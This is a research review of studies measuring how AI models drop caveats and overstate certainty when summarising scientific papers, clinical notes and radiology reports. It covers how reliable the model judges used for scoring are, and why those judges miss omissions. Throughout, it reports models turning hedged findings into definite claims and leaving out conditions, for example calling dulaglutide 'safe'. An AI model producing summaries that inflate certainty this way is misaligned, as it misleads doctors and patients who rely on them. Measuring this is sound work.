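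For the main validation, 129 people compared 240 pairs of scientific sentences on the same five-point scale. Each person rated 20 pairs, which gives nearly 11 ratings per pair. They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. Belem and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It averaged 0.34 for people and was 0.47 for the model judge.

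This makes the judge a better guide to the general opinion than one typical person would be, but 0.47 is still far from 1, so the judge isn't reliable on a given sentence. The validation covered only single sentences about science, whereas the researchers also used the judge for radiology reports and whole documents. For a document, the program must first find the passage in the output that corresponds to each claim in the source. Belem and colleagues checked this version on 160 controlled rewrites of medical reports, but not against human ratings, and they call the results initial evidence. A claim with no counterpart in the output has no δ, so a caveat that disappears completely doesn't count as certainty distortion.

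### Cue-target pairs

Du and colleagues also count disappearances. They split each uncertain statement into a target, which is the clinical finding, and a cue, which is the wording that shows how sure the writer was. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is "pulmonary embolism" and the cue is "cannot be excluded". Each cue belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and "non-asserted", which covers findings a doctor plans to check for without saying whether they are present.

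The target retained rate is the share of all targets in the source that also appear in the AI text. The uncertainty retained rate is the share of those retained targets that keep the same level of uncertainty. Three more rates give the shares of retained targets whose uncertainty changed: those that lost their cue and became definite statements, those whose wording moved part of the way towards certainty, and those whose wording became less certain.

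Suppose a report contains ten hedged findings. The summary includes seven of them, and three of the seven keep their level.

| What happened to the finding | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in the summary | 7 of 10 | Target retained rate, 70% |
| Appears at the same level | 3 of 7 | Uncertainty retained rate, 43% |
| Appears as a definite fact | 3 of 7 | Certainty assertion rate, 43% |
| Appears with a weaker hedge | 1 of 7 | Partial certainty rate, 14% |

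Only three of the original ten findings reach the reader intact, and this 30% is the product of the first two rates. The uncertainty retained rate can be misleadingly high on its own, because a summary that dropped nine findings and hedged the tenth correctly would score 100%. Neither rate shows whether the missing findings mattered.

To build the test, Du and colleagues extracted 9,184 cue-target pairs from 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They used fixed rules instead of a language model, so that language models would not be tested against answers that a language model had produced. Two of the researchers, who had medical backgrounds, reviewed 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average, which implies that about 18% of the pairs used to score models are wrong. Agreement between the two reviewers was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.61,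 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

About 35% of the pairs are denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia" rather than hedges, so the uncertainty retained rate partly measures whether models keep the word "no". Between 7% and 16% of the surviving findings fall outside all four published categories. The program recognises a finding only by its wording or through a medical dictionary of synonyms, so it may count a finding as missing when a patient-friendly version describes it in everyday words.

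The two measures can disagree about the same text. Deleting "possible pneumonia" from a discharge summary lowers the target retained rate but leaves certainty distortion unchanged. The model judge might score a change from "appears to be" to "likely" as a small increase in certainty, but Du and colleagues put both phrases at the "probable" level, so their measure records no change. Neither measure covers conditions such as the temperature limit in the pump report.

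### Model judges and missing facts

A simpler approach would be to give a language model the source and the summary and ask what the summary leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

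Scoring a judge requires notes in which exactly what is missing is known. Clinicians' own notes are unreliable as an answer key, because an audit of 98 found that all of them differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. Some had lost hedges, including one in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Scoring a summary by its resemblance to such a note would penalise it for keeping the doubt.

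So they built their own key. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note until it contained them, and then removed one fact to make a flawed copy. Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, and 44% of the attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed a later check. The final set has 298 pairs with an omission and 202 in which the flawed copy contains an added or altered statement.

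Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of the judge, one for each combination of three choices: whether it checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it was asked once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

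That comparison makes the task easier than it is in practice, where there is no correct copy to compare with. When the version that did best on pairs judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. A judge from a different model family did somewhat better on single notes but was still much worse at detecting omissions than additions.

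They also tried three wordings of the prompt for a judge they already used in production. The original prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors".

| Prompt | Score on pairs | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions added | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line didn't help. The judge did better when asked directly about omissions, but it still missed three-quarters of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged one in eight complete notes.

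Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that an omission leaves no text to examine. A judge can compare a wrong dose with the transcript but has nothing to compare when an allergy is missing. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test of language models on other kinds of text, in which models found omissions much more easily when a marker showed where the text had been. Such markers don't help in real use, because anyone who could place one would already know about the omission.

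Breaking the question into small checks worked better. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then decides whether the note contains each one. On pairs the researchers had set aside, this method averaged 0.786 on omissions, while three runs of the best of the eight judges scored between 0.531 and 0.649. A judge that had a similar list but still gave one overall score reached 0.634, so the list alone explained only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact. Extra time to reason raised an ordinary judge's score only to 0.670.

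Averaging the verdicts can hide an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note whenever any critical fact was absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes, and cost about 45 cents a note. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one, with room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms for about 5 cents. Both methods missed most of the notes with an omission. On real notes from commercial scribes, the same settings raised far more false alarms, 22% and 44%, although some of those notes may have had faults that earlier reviewers missed.

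When the fact still appeared somewhere else in the note, the fact-by-fact rule caught none of the 57 cases and the long prompt caught four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a reader who went to the expected section would not find it. The Boeing slide had a similar problem, because the decisive caveat was present but in the wrong place. If AI summaries also move caveats instead of deleting them, the best current detectors will probably miss the change.

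The missing items in this study were mostly clinical facts, such as an allergy or an examination result, rather than caveats. The same weakness probably applies to caveats, because a deleted caveat also leaves no text to check, but nobody has yet run this experiment on caveats alone. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

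### Checklists for certainty

Sheth and colleagues also split one large judgement into smaller ones, by generating thirty questions for judging summaries. Six of the questions are under the heading "Certainty Calibration", including one on whether the summary omits words like "may" or "suggests", one on whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact, and one on whether it preserves distinctions such as "likely" versus "possible". A question about missing conditions and exceptions is under a different heading.

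A model answers every question with a score from 1 to 10, and a program averages the scores within each of the five headings. A small neural network, trained on human-labelled English examples, converts the five averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. On summaries of BBC news articles in eight other languages, the verdicts were right 74.9% of the time, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally. The same model was right 70.1% of the time when asked for a verdict directly, and the best competing checklist was right 72.0% of the time.

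The improvement is modest and concerns faithfulness in general. Sheth and colleagues did not test whether the certainty questions catch lost hedges. The headings wouldn't measure certainty separately anyway, because all five include some version of the question about tentative claims becoming definite.

The results on clinical notes also suggest that model judges are bad at answering open questions about missing content, such as "Does the summary omit a critical qualifying condition?" G-Eval, which scores a text on several general criteria, reached only 0.568 on omissions in the notes, no better than an ordinary judge. A checklist of about 25 items written for each consultation reached 0.647, and a fuller list of about 62 facts reached 0.817. For the pump report, a better question would be "Does the summary mention that there are no data on seals with more than a year of service?" To write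 such questions, a person or program must first list the caveats in the source.

### What low agreement means for the rates

An alpha of 0.25 is a reason for caution about every percentage based on judgements of certainty. People agree well on obvious cases. When three of the researchers working with Belem labelled sentences that a model had deliberately strengthened or weakened, their agreement was 0.74 on a kappa scale, compared with 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about slight changes, which the certainty distortion measure gives full weight. A rule that counted only clear changes would give lower rates for the same texts.

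Random errors by a judge also exaggerate how often models distort certainty and understate any lean towards inflation. Suppose that 20 of 100 rewrites are more certain than their sources, 10 are less certain and 70 are unchanged. If the judge mistakes 14 of the unchanged ones for changes, seven each way, the results show 27 increases and 17 decreases. The distortion rate rises from 30% to 44%, while the ratio of increases to decreases falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If the judge errs upward more often than downward, as nine against four might suggest, part of the measured lean could come from the judge. Comparisons between two models or two prompts are safer than either figure alone, provided that the judge makes similar errors on both.

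Some of the disagreement comes from readers interpreting the same words differently, not from error. One reader may see real doubt in "the results suggest" while another takes it as a formality, and a summary that drops the phrase changes the message only for the first. A fixed list of levels, like the one for clinical cues, hides this variation without removing it. The kappa of 0.61 for that list shows only that two reviewers agreed fairly well on whether the program had extracted the right words, which is easier to judge than how certain the words sound.

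Rates from the two measures can't be compared, because one measure counts any noticeable change in a claim and the other counts moves between five levels. Neither measures whether a reader would act differently, which Du and colleagues plan to study with clinicians.

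## Tests on summaries of scientific research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their source texts. They used features such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, which is easier to agree on than how certain it sounds. This is the main study of how often AI summaries of research drop conditions, though the models it tested are now old. The main evidence on hedges comes from Belem and colleagues, who used newer models but mostly had them reword single sentences.

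### How the study counted broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee coded a text as having a "generalised conclusion" if it stated any result in one of three ways. The first is a generic claim, such as "parental warmth is protective", which leaves out how many people the result covers. The second is the present tense, because "the drug lowers blood pressure" sounds like a general truth, while "the drug lowered blood pressure" describes the patients in one trial. The third is a recommendation, such as saying doctors should offer a therapy when the source reports only that patients benefited from it. They counted a model as overgeneralising if its summary had a generalised conclusion and the source did not.

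Ten models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Three of the models also summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies. Four of the ten were popular in early 2024, and the other six were newer models tested in March 2025. The researchers varied the prompt and the temperature and repeated some tests, which gave 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

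Two specialists labelled the texts using rules registered in advance. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, independently labelled 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. The two main coders apparently knew each text's origin, but agreement this high makes much bias unlikely.

### Results by model

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

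| Developer | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50; ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 70B: 51; LLaMA 3.3 70B: 89 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek: 46 |

The six newer models broadened the conclusions of 14 to 71 abstracts in 100 and narrowed those of only 2 to 5. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made most of the models overgeneralise more.

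In a regression that controlled for prompt and temperature, six of the ten models generalised conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of faithfulness, because it produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the number in the originals and one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. Its p-value was 0.064, compared with 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, which would also have missed the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis. The data clearly separate Claude 2 from LLaMA 3.3, but they don't divide all ten models neatly into faithful and unfaithful ones.

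Nearly all of the effect comes from medical research, at least for the four older models, the only ones that also summarised abstracts from general science journals. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals shows that 88 of the 100 general science abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's, 83 of LLaMA 2's and 86 of Claude 2's. The models could hardly have scored worse than the originals, because a summary can't count as overgeneralised if its source already makes one broad claim, even if the summary broadens others. Top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so their abstracts give a model more to change.

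Some kinds of change were also more common than others. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic claim in 51 of its 200 summaries and switched from past to present tense in 41, but it added a recommendation in only 5 and removed one in 7. The other three older models also removed recommendations more often than they added them. This is mildly reassuring, because recommendations bear most directly on what a reader does. The study does not give this breakdown for the newer models.

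One summary by LLaMA 3.3 shows how much a generic claim can leave out. The abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it called the drug safe although the abstract's conclusion did not mention safety.

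### Models against expert summarisers

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. The expert summaries did not generalise significantly more or less often than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalised far more often than the expert summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

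An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that the models generalised about five times as often. If the experts had generalised in 30% of their summaries, for example, their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the models odds of about 2.08, which would mean they generalised in 68% of summaries, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

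The single figure also combines results from models that performed very differently. The odds ratio was about 2 for one set of GPT-4 Turbo summaries, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The human summaries used for comparison came from unusually careful writers. Press officers and marketing departments have more reason to hype results, as the researchers acknowledge, and their summaries might have scored much worse.

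### Is a broad claim a mistake?

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the study's counts but disputes what they mean. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious and compressed parts of a paper, so almost any change to their wording will look like exaggeration. He adds that scientists routinely generalise from their results in the discussion section, and often go further than the models did. People read summaries to find out what a study means, and he thinks explaining that involves some broadening. In his view, the study detects departures from the text but can't distinguish an unjustified claim from a reasonable inference.

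Peters and Chin-Yee had already conceded much of this. They wrote that generic claims can make science easier to understand, that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now, and that they had not assessed whether any generalisation was justified. They judged summaries against the source text. They argue that when someone asks only for a summary, any change in scope is a fault, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence. Peters later told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one realises that it has changed the meaning.

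The results for full articles partly answer Grawitch. The models had the discussion sections to work from, and their summaries still generalised much more often than the articles did (odds ratio 6.72). If the models had only been repeating the researchers' own broad interpretations, the articles should have generalised as often as the summaries.

But Grawitch is right that the coding treats trivial and serious changes alike. In one of the study's examples, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Few patients or doctors would choose differently because of the tense. The dulaglutide summary could affect a prescription, yet each counts as one overgeneralisation. A test that looked for caveats relevant to decisions would separate them.

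The coding also misses some dangerous omissions. The misleading summary of the pump report, "Of 200 new seals tested, 2 leaked", is quantified and in the past tense, so it would be coded as a restricted conclusion. A summary can broaden a claim while keeping its hedge, and many of the models' generalised conclusions contained words like "suggests" or "may". So the share of ChatGPT-4o's summaries that would mislead someone could be higher or lower than 65%.

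Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues later moved slightly towards Grawitch's position in *Generics in science communication* (2026). They found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified a broad reading of a generic claim by citing related findings or scientific consensus, and they thought this was sometimes appropriate. They still warned that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

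### Changes in certainty

A model can also change how certain a finding sounds without changing its scope. Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 scientific findings, each a single sentence from a paper in a field such as biology, computer science or psychology. The models either paraphrased the finding or rewrote it as if for *The New York Times*. The table shows the share of rewrites that made the finding sound more or less certain than the original did.

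| Model | Paraphrase | News style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

Because the model judge makes mistakes, the gap between the two tasks is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, which had the highest rates in news style, used the phrasing of science journalism, such as scientists "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' first-person phrasing, such as "We find", and changed less.

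On average across the five models, 27% of paraphrases were more certain than the original and 24% were less certain. In news style, the figures were 40% and 25%. Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and Qwen3 increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often.

Summaries could lean somewhat toward certainty simply because a heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident findings. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the tentative findings more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also made about a fifth of the confident findings more certain.

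Most of these models are small, cheap versions, so the researchers repeated the news task with larger ones. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 56% of findings, compared with 75% for Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 70%, slightly fewer than Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 distorted 46%, about the same as nano, but mostly by weakening claims: 31% of its rewrites were less certain than the source and 15% were more certain. A bias towards certainty is therefore common in these models, but at least one large model had the opposite bias.

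Belem and colleagues also tested whether the distortion builds up when a model paraphrases its own output five times. The process resembles the way NASA's findings on the foam strike passed from one meeting to the next. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase and later ones added little. This doesn't support the prediction that each round loses more, but the test used paraphrases, which keep roughly the same length, rather than summaries.

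The researchers' closest test to ordinary summarising used 500 whole abstracts from the social and life sciences, which the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised. The researchers matched each claim in an abstract with its counterpart in the output and compared their certainty. Only 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, but increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to 1. The researchers call this initial evidence because they haven't checked the matching method against human ratings. The published rates combine the three tasks, so there is no separate figure for summaries, and they exclude claims that the models left out completely.

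### How people compare

People exaggerate science too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies in which press releases tended to sensationalise the papers they announced. Drawing on earlier research, Belem and colleagues put the share of findings that become inflated in the media at around 30%. Their models raised certainty in a larger share of news-style rewrites, 40%, but the older studies measured exaggeration differently.

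By the same judge's count, human-written news stories about the same 397 findings distorted certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. Belem and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled test. The journalists had whole papers and their own editorial aims, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to imitate a newspaper. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the models just reproduce the average distortion in science news.

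People also overstated findings when publicizing the study by Peters and Chin-Yee. Utrecht University's press office announced in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study had not checked whether any conclusion was accurate, and the 73% came from one model with one prompt. Live Science reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, and none of the 600 were by Llama.

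In one test, models kept closer to the source's wording than researchers did, so straying from that wording doesn't seem to be what makes models less reliable than experts. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 short summaries, mostly one sentence long, that researchers had written for annotated reference lists, and had five open models summarise the same abstracts. On average, 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. Lyu and Ke did not measure hedges, and a summary that takes most of its words from an abstract can still leave out "may".

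*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026) compared experts with AI on a harder task. Ten specialists each wrote 200 to 300 words on one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. An AI system answered the same questions by searching a database of medical papers, summarising each relevant abstract and combining the summaries. The researchers ran it with three models: Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The specialists then rated the answers to questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them.

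| Author | Correctness (out of 10) | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 6.12 |

In 50 comparisons of four summaries each, the specialists preferred the human summary 26 times and correctly identified it 32 times. Sonnet's scores did not differ significantly from the experts' on any measure, but ten questions may have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

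The rating form had no separate item for lost caveats, so the scores can't show whether the AI summaries hid more uncertainty, but the written comments give a hint. Some reviewers valued expert judgement on controversial topics, including a remark that it was "too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". In eight comments, reviewers gave expert opinion or judgement as a reason for thinking a summary was human, and in seven of them they were right. A summary without such remarks can still score well for correctness, because leaving them out doesn't make anything in it false.

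### Tests of the newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the caveats that the latest frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, omit when they summarise single scientific papers. Grawitch tried the three prompts from the 2025 study on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalisation. He had the models summarise only one article, the 2025 study itself, and calls the test anecdotal.

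Two other papers test for related faults. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 AI summaries of clinical trials on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for none. The lowest average score, 1.55, was for claims that the trial record did not support. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests, among other things, whether models weaken false or controversial claims when summarising documents that contain them. Adding doubt to a dubious claim may help the user, but it still makes the summary unfaithful to the source.

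*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the closest evidence on frontier models, although it tested literature advice instead of summaries. Six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, searched for earlier papers and answered whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the systems could not see.

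GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. It answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with a much longer history for each user. The answer omitted those conditions, which made the paper's result seem to cover the question.

Such overstatements were common. In 43 cases the systems described a cited paper as answering all of the question, or all but one element of it, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. AI models did all the grading, and most questions were about machine learning, so the rate may not apply to other fields or to ordinary summaries. But the systems could usually identify a paper's limits when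 asked directly, even though they had left those limits out of their answers.

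## Tests on medical and legal documents

If a summary of a patient's notes shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a doctor may start treatment straight away instead of ordering another scan. The doctor may also stop looking for other causes of the symptoms.

Du and colleagues measured how often language models make this kind of change. They gave their 1,200 clinical documents, with findings graded at five levels of uncertainty, to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

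### Handoff summaries and versions for patients

Each model wrote a concise handoff summary for the clinician taking over the patient's care, and a plain-language version for the patient or a relative that was supposed to keep the same meaning. The table shows the results for prompts that didn't mention uncertainty. The last column is the product of the first two rates.

| Task and model | Findings kept | Kept findings at the original level | Kept findings turned into definite statements | All findings that came through intact |
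|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 34% | 45% | 11% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 38% | 43% | 18% |

Every model preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the findings it included into definite statements. Only 1% to 2% of the included findings became more hedged. Telling the models to keep hedged statements hedged helped, but even in the best result with that instruction, the level of certainty changed for more than a third of the included findings.

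The missing findings are easier to excuse in the handoff summaries, because the prompt limited them to the most important information. The patient versions were supposed to keep the meaning, but they did worse on both measures. Some of that gap may arise because the scoring program handles everyday wording poorly.

The share of definite statements may also be too high. Du and colleagues do not explain how their program recognised hedges in the models' own wording. If it used the same fixed list of phrases as it did for the source documents, it would count "there is a chance of pneumonia" as a definite statement, because "a chance of" is not on the list. It would also count a model's rewording of a denial, such as "the scan did not show pneumonia", as definite. Denials and labelling errors are both common in the test set.

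The published results don't show whether models lose "possible" more often than "probable", because the rewriting scores combine all five levels. The nearest evidence comes from a separate test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read short extracts and classified 500 findings by level, 100 from each. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false ones.

| Level | Example of wording | One finding at a time | Two to five together |
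|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Probable | "likely" | 72.2 | 82.7 |
| Possible | "may represent" | 67.0 | 76.2 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| Non-asserted | "rule out" | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The model was worst at recognising "possible", the most common level in the documents after denials. The scale itself may have caused some of the confusion. Du and colleagues list "suspicious for" under "probable" in one place and "possible" in another, and their full list has "could be" under both "possible" and "non-asserted". Even so, the model named the right level for 78% of single findings, so it could usually recognise a hedge when asked about it, much as the literature-search systems in the previous section could identify a paper's limits.

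These results describe small or inexpensive models from 2025, and nobody has published the same test on the top models of late 2026. The documents were also unusual because the researchers favoured ones that expressed many levels of uncertainty. Routine notes with few hedges would give a model fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Radiology reports

Belem and colleagues tested newer models on 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models either paraphrased each sentence or simplified it for a patient. The table shows how often the result sounded more or less certain than the original.

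| Model | Paraphrase | Simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These rates are well below the same models' rates on scientific findings, which ranged from 37.5% to 75.3%. Four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The fifth, Llama, lowered it more often than it raised it.

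For most of the models Belem and colleagues tested, simplifying a sentence did less damage than paraphrasing it. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that writing patient versions did more damage than their other task. The prompts may explain this difference. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve all clinical information and not to add interpretations when simplifying, but gave no such warning for paraphrasing.

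Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of paraphrased radiology sentences, about the same as Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed 19%, mostly by making the finding sound more certain (16% of all sentences). The same model mostly weakened claims when it rewrote science as news, so a model's tendency in one kind of document may not carry over to another.

When the models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Most sentences there are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which give a model little to distort. Reports averaged about six sentences, so roughly one sentence changed for every three to eight reports. These results are provisional, like those for whole abstracts.

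The two studies' figures, 2% and 45%, differ partly because the studies count different things. Du and colleagues counted only findings that carried a hedge or a denial, in documents that averaged 572 words. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence in much shorter reports. The closest comparison is with the least certain sentences in the radiology test, which the models made more certain in 25% to 30% of cases. These mostly small models therefore seem to strengthen between a quarter and two-fifths of the hedged medical findings they keep. The lower figure deserves more trust because the judge used to produce it compared meanings rather than relying on a list of phrases.

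Clinicians also make uncertain statements sound more certain. In 53 of the clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited, omitted uncertainty was the third most common kind of discrepancy, after missing facts and outright errors. No published study appears to have given clinicians and models the same records to summarise and then counted the hedges each dropped.

### Repeated rewriting

Medical information often passes through several documents, such as a scan report, a discharge summary and then a letter. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues repeated their five-pass paraphrasing test on the radiology sentences.

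Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Across the models, the tendency to raise certainty generally grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first pass and the fifth, while the share of sentences that became less certain barely changed. For scientific findings, by contrast, most of the change came in the first pass.

One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). In a later version, the effusions "may be present", and in a still later one they "are present". No single step looks outrageous, but the last version presents fluid that the radiologist only suspected as a definite finding.

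The radiology results support the prediction from the Columbia case that uncertainty keeps disappearing as people or programs restate a finding, but they don't show that the loss speeds up. Haiku's first pass made about 20% of the sentences more certain, and the next four passes added an average of 5 percentage points each, bringing the total to about 40%. If every pass had strengthened a fifth of the sentences that were still unaffected, the total would have been about two-thirds, so some sentences are evidently less likely to change than others.

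In the two models that Belem and colleagues examined sentence by sentence, a radiology finding that had become more certain rarely reversed, while one that had become less certain was more likely to do so. The radiology texts also contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so more hedges could be lost at each step. The researchers suggest that this may explain the difference between the two fields.

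Unlike in this chain, each document in a real one would probably be shorter than the last. Nobody has measured how repeated summarising affects hedges in medical documents.

### Hedges in speech

People hedge differently in speech than in writing. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied hedging in 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about subjects such as cancer treatment and vaccines. They separated conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", from formal ones, such as "it is considered that". They used a small model, Qwen2 7B, to summarise the transcripts.

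In the summaries, conversational hedges fell by about four-fifths, to 9 per 1,000 words, while formal hedges rose slightly, to 5 per 1,000. Words that express certainty also became rarer, and technical and institutional terms made up a larger share of the text. The summaries therefore read more like written explanations, rather than simply sounding surer than the speakers.

The researchers then asked another model whether each video was medically sound or contained false or misleading health information. The model labeled 1 of the 64 false videos as sound when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. Its overall accuracy was 90.5% with transcripts and 54.1% with summaries.

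That drop looks worse than it is, because a program that called every video false would have been right 86% of the time. The model came close to doing that with full transcripts, when it rejected even 6 of the 10 sound videos. With summaries, it rejected only 2 of the 10. The summaries made the model more likely to accept both sound and false videos, which improved its accuracy on the few sound ones but seriously reduced it on the false ones.

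The lost hedges may not be why more false videos were mistaken for sound ones. In another version of the test, a model picked out health-related sentences and kept their original wording. The rate of hedges did not change significantly, but the number of these mistakes still rose from 1 to 9. In eight videos that were checked, the model had missed 77% of the relevant sentences. One researcher assigned all the labels, and the hedge counts came from a short list of expressions, so the study is better evidence of a change in style than of its effects.

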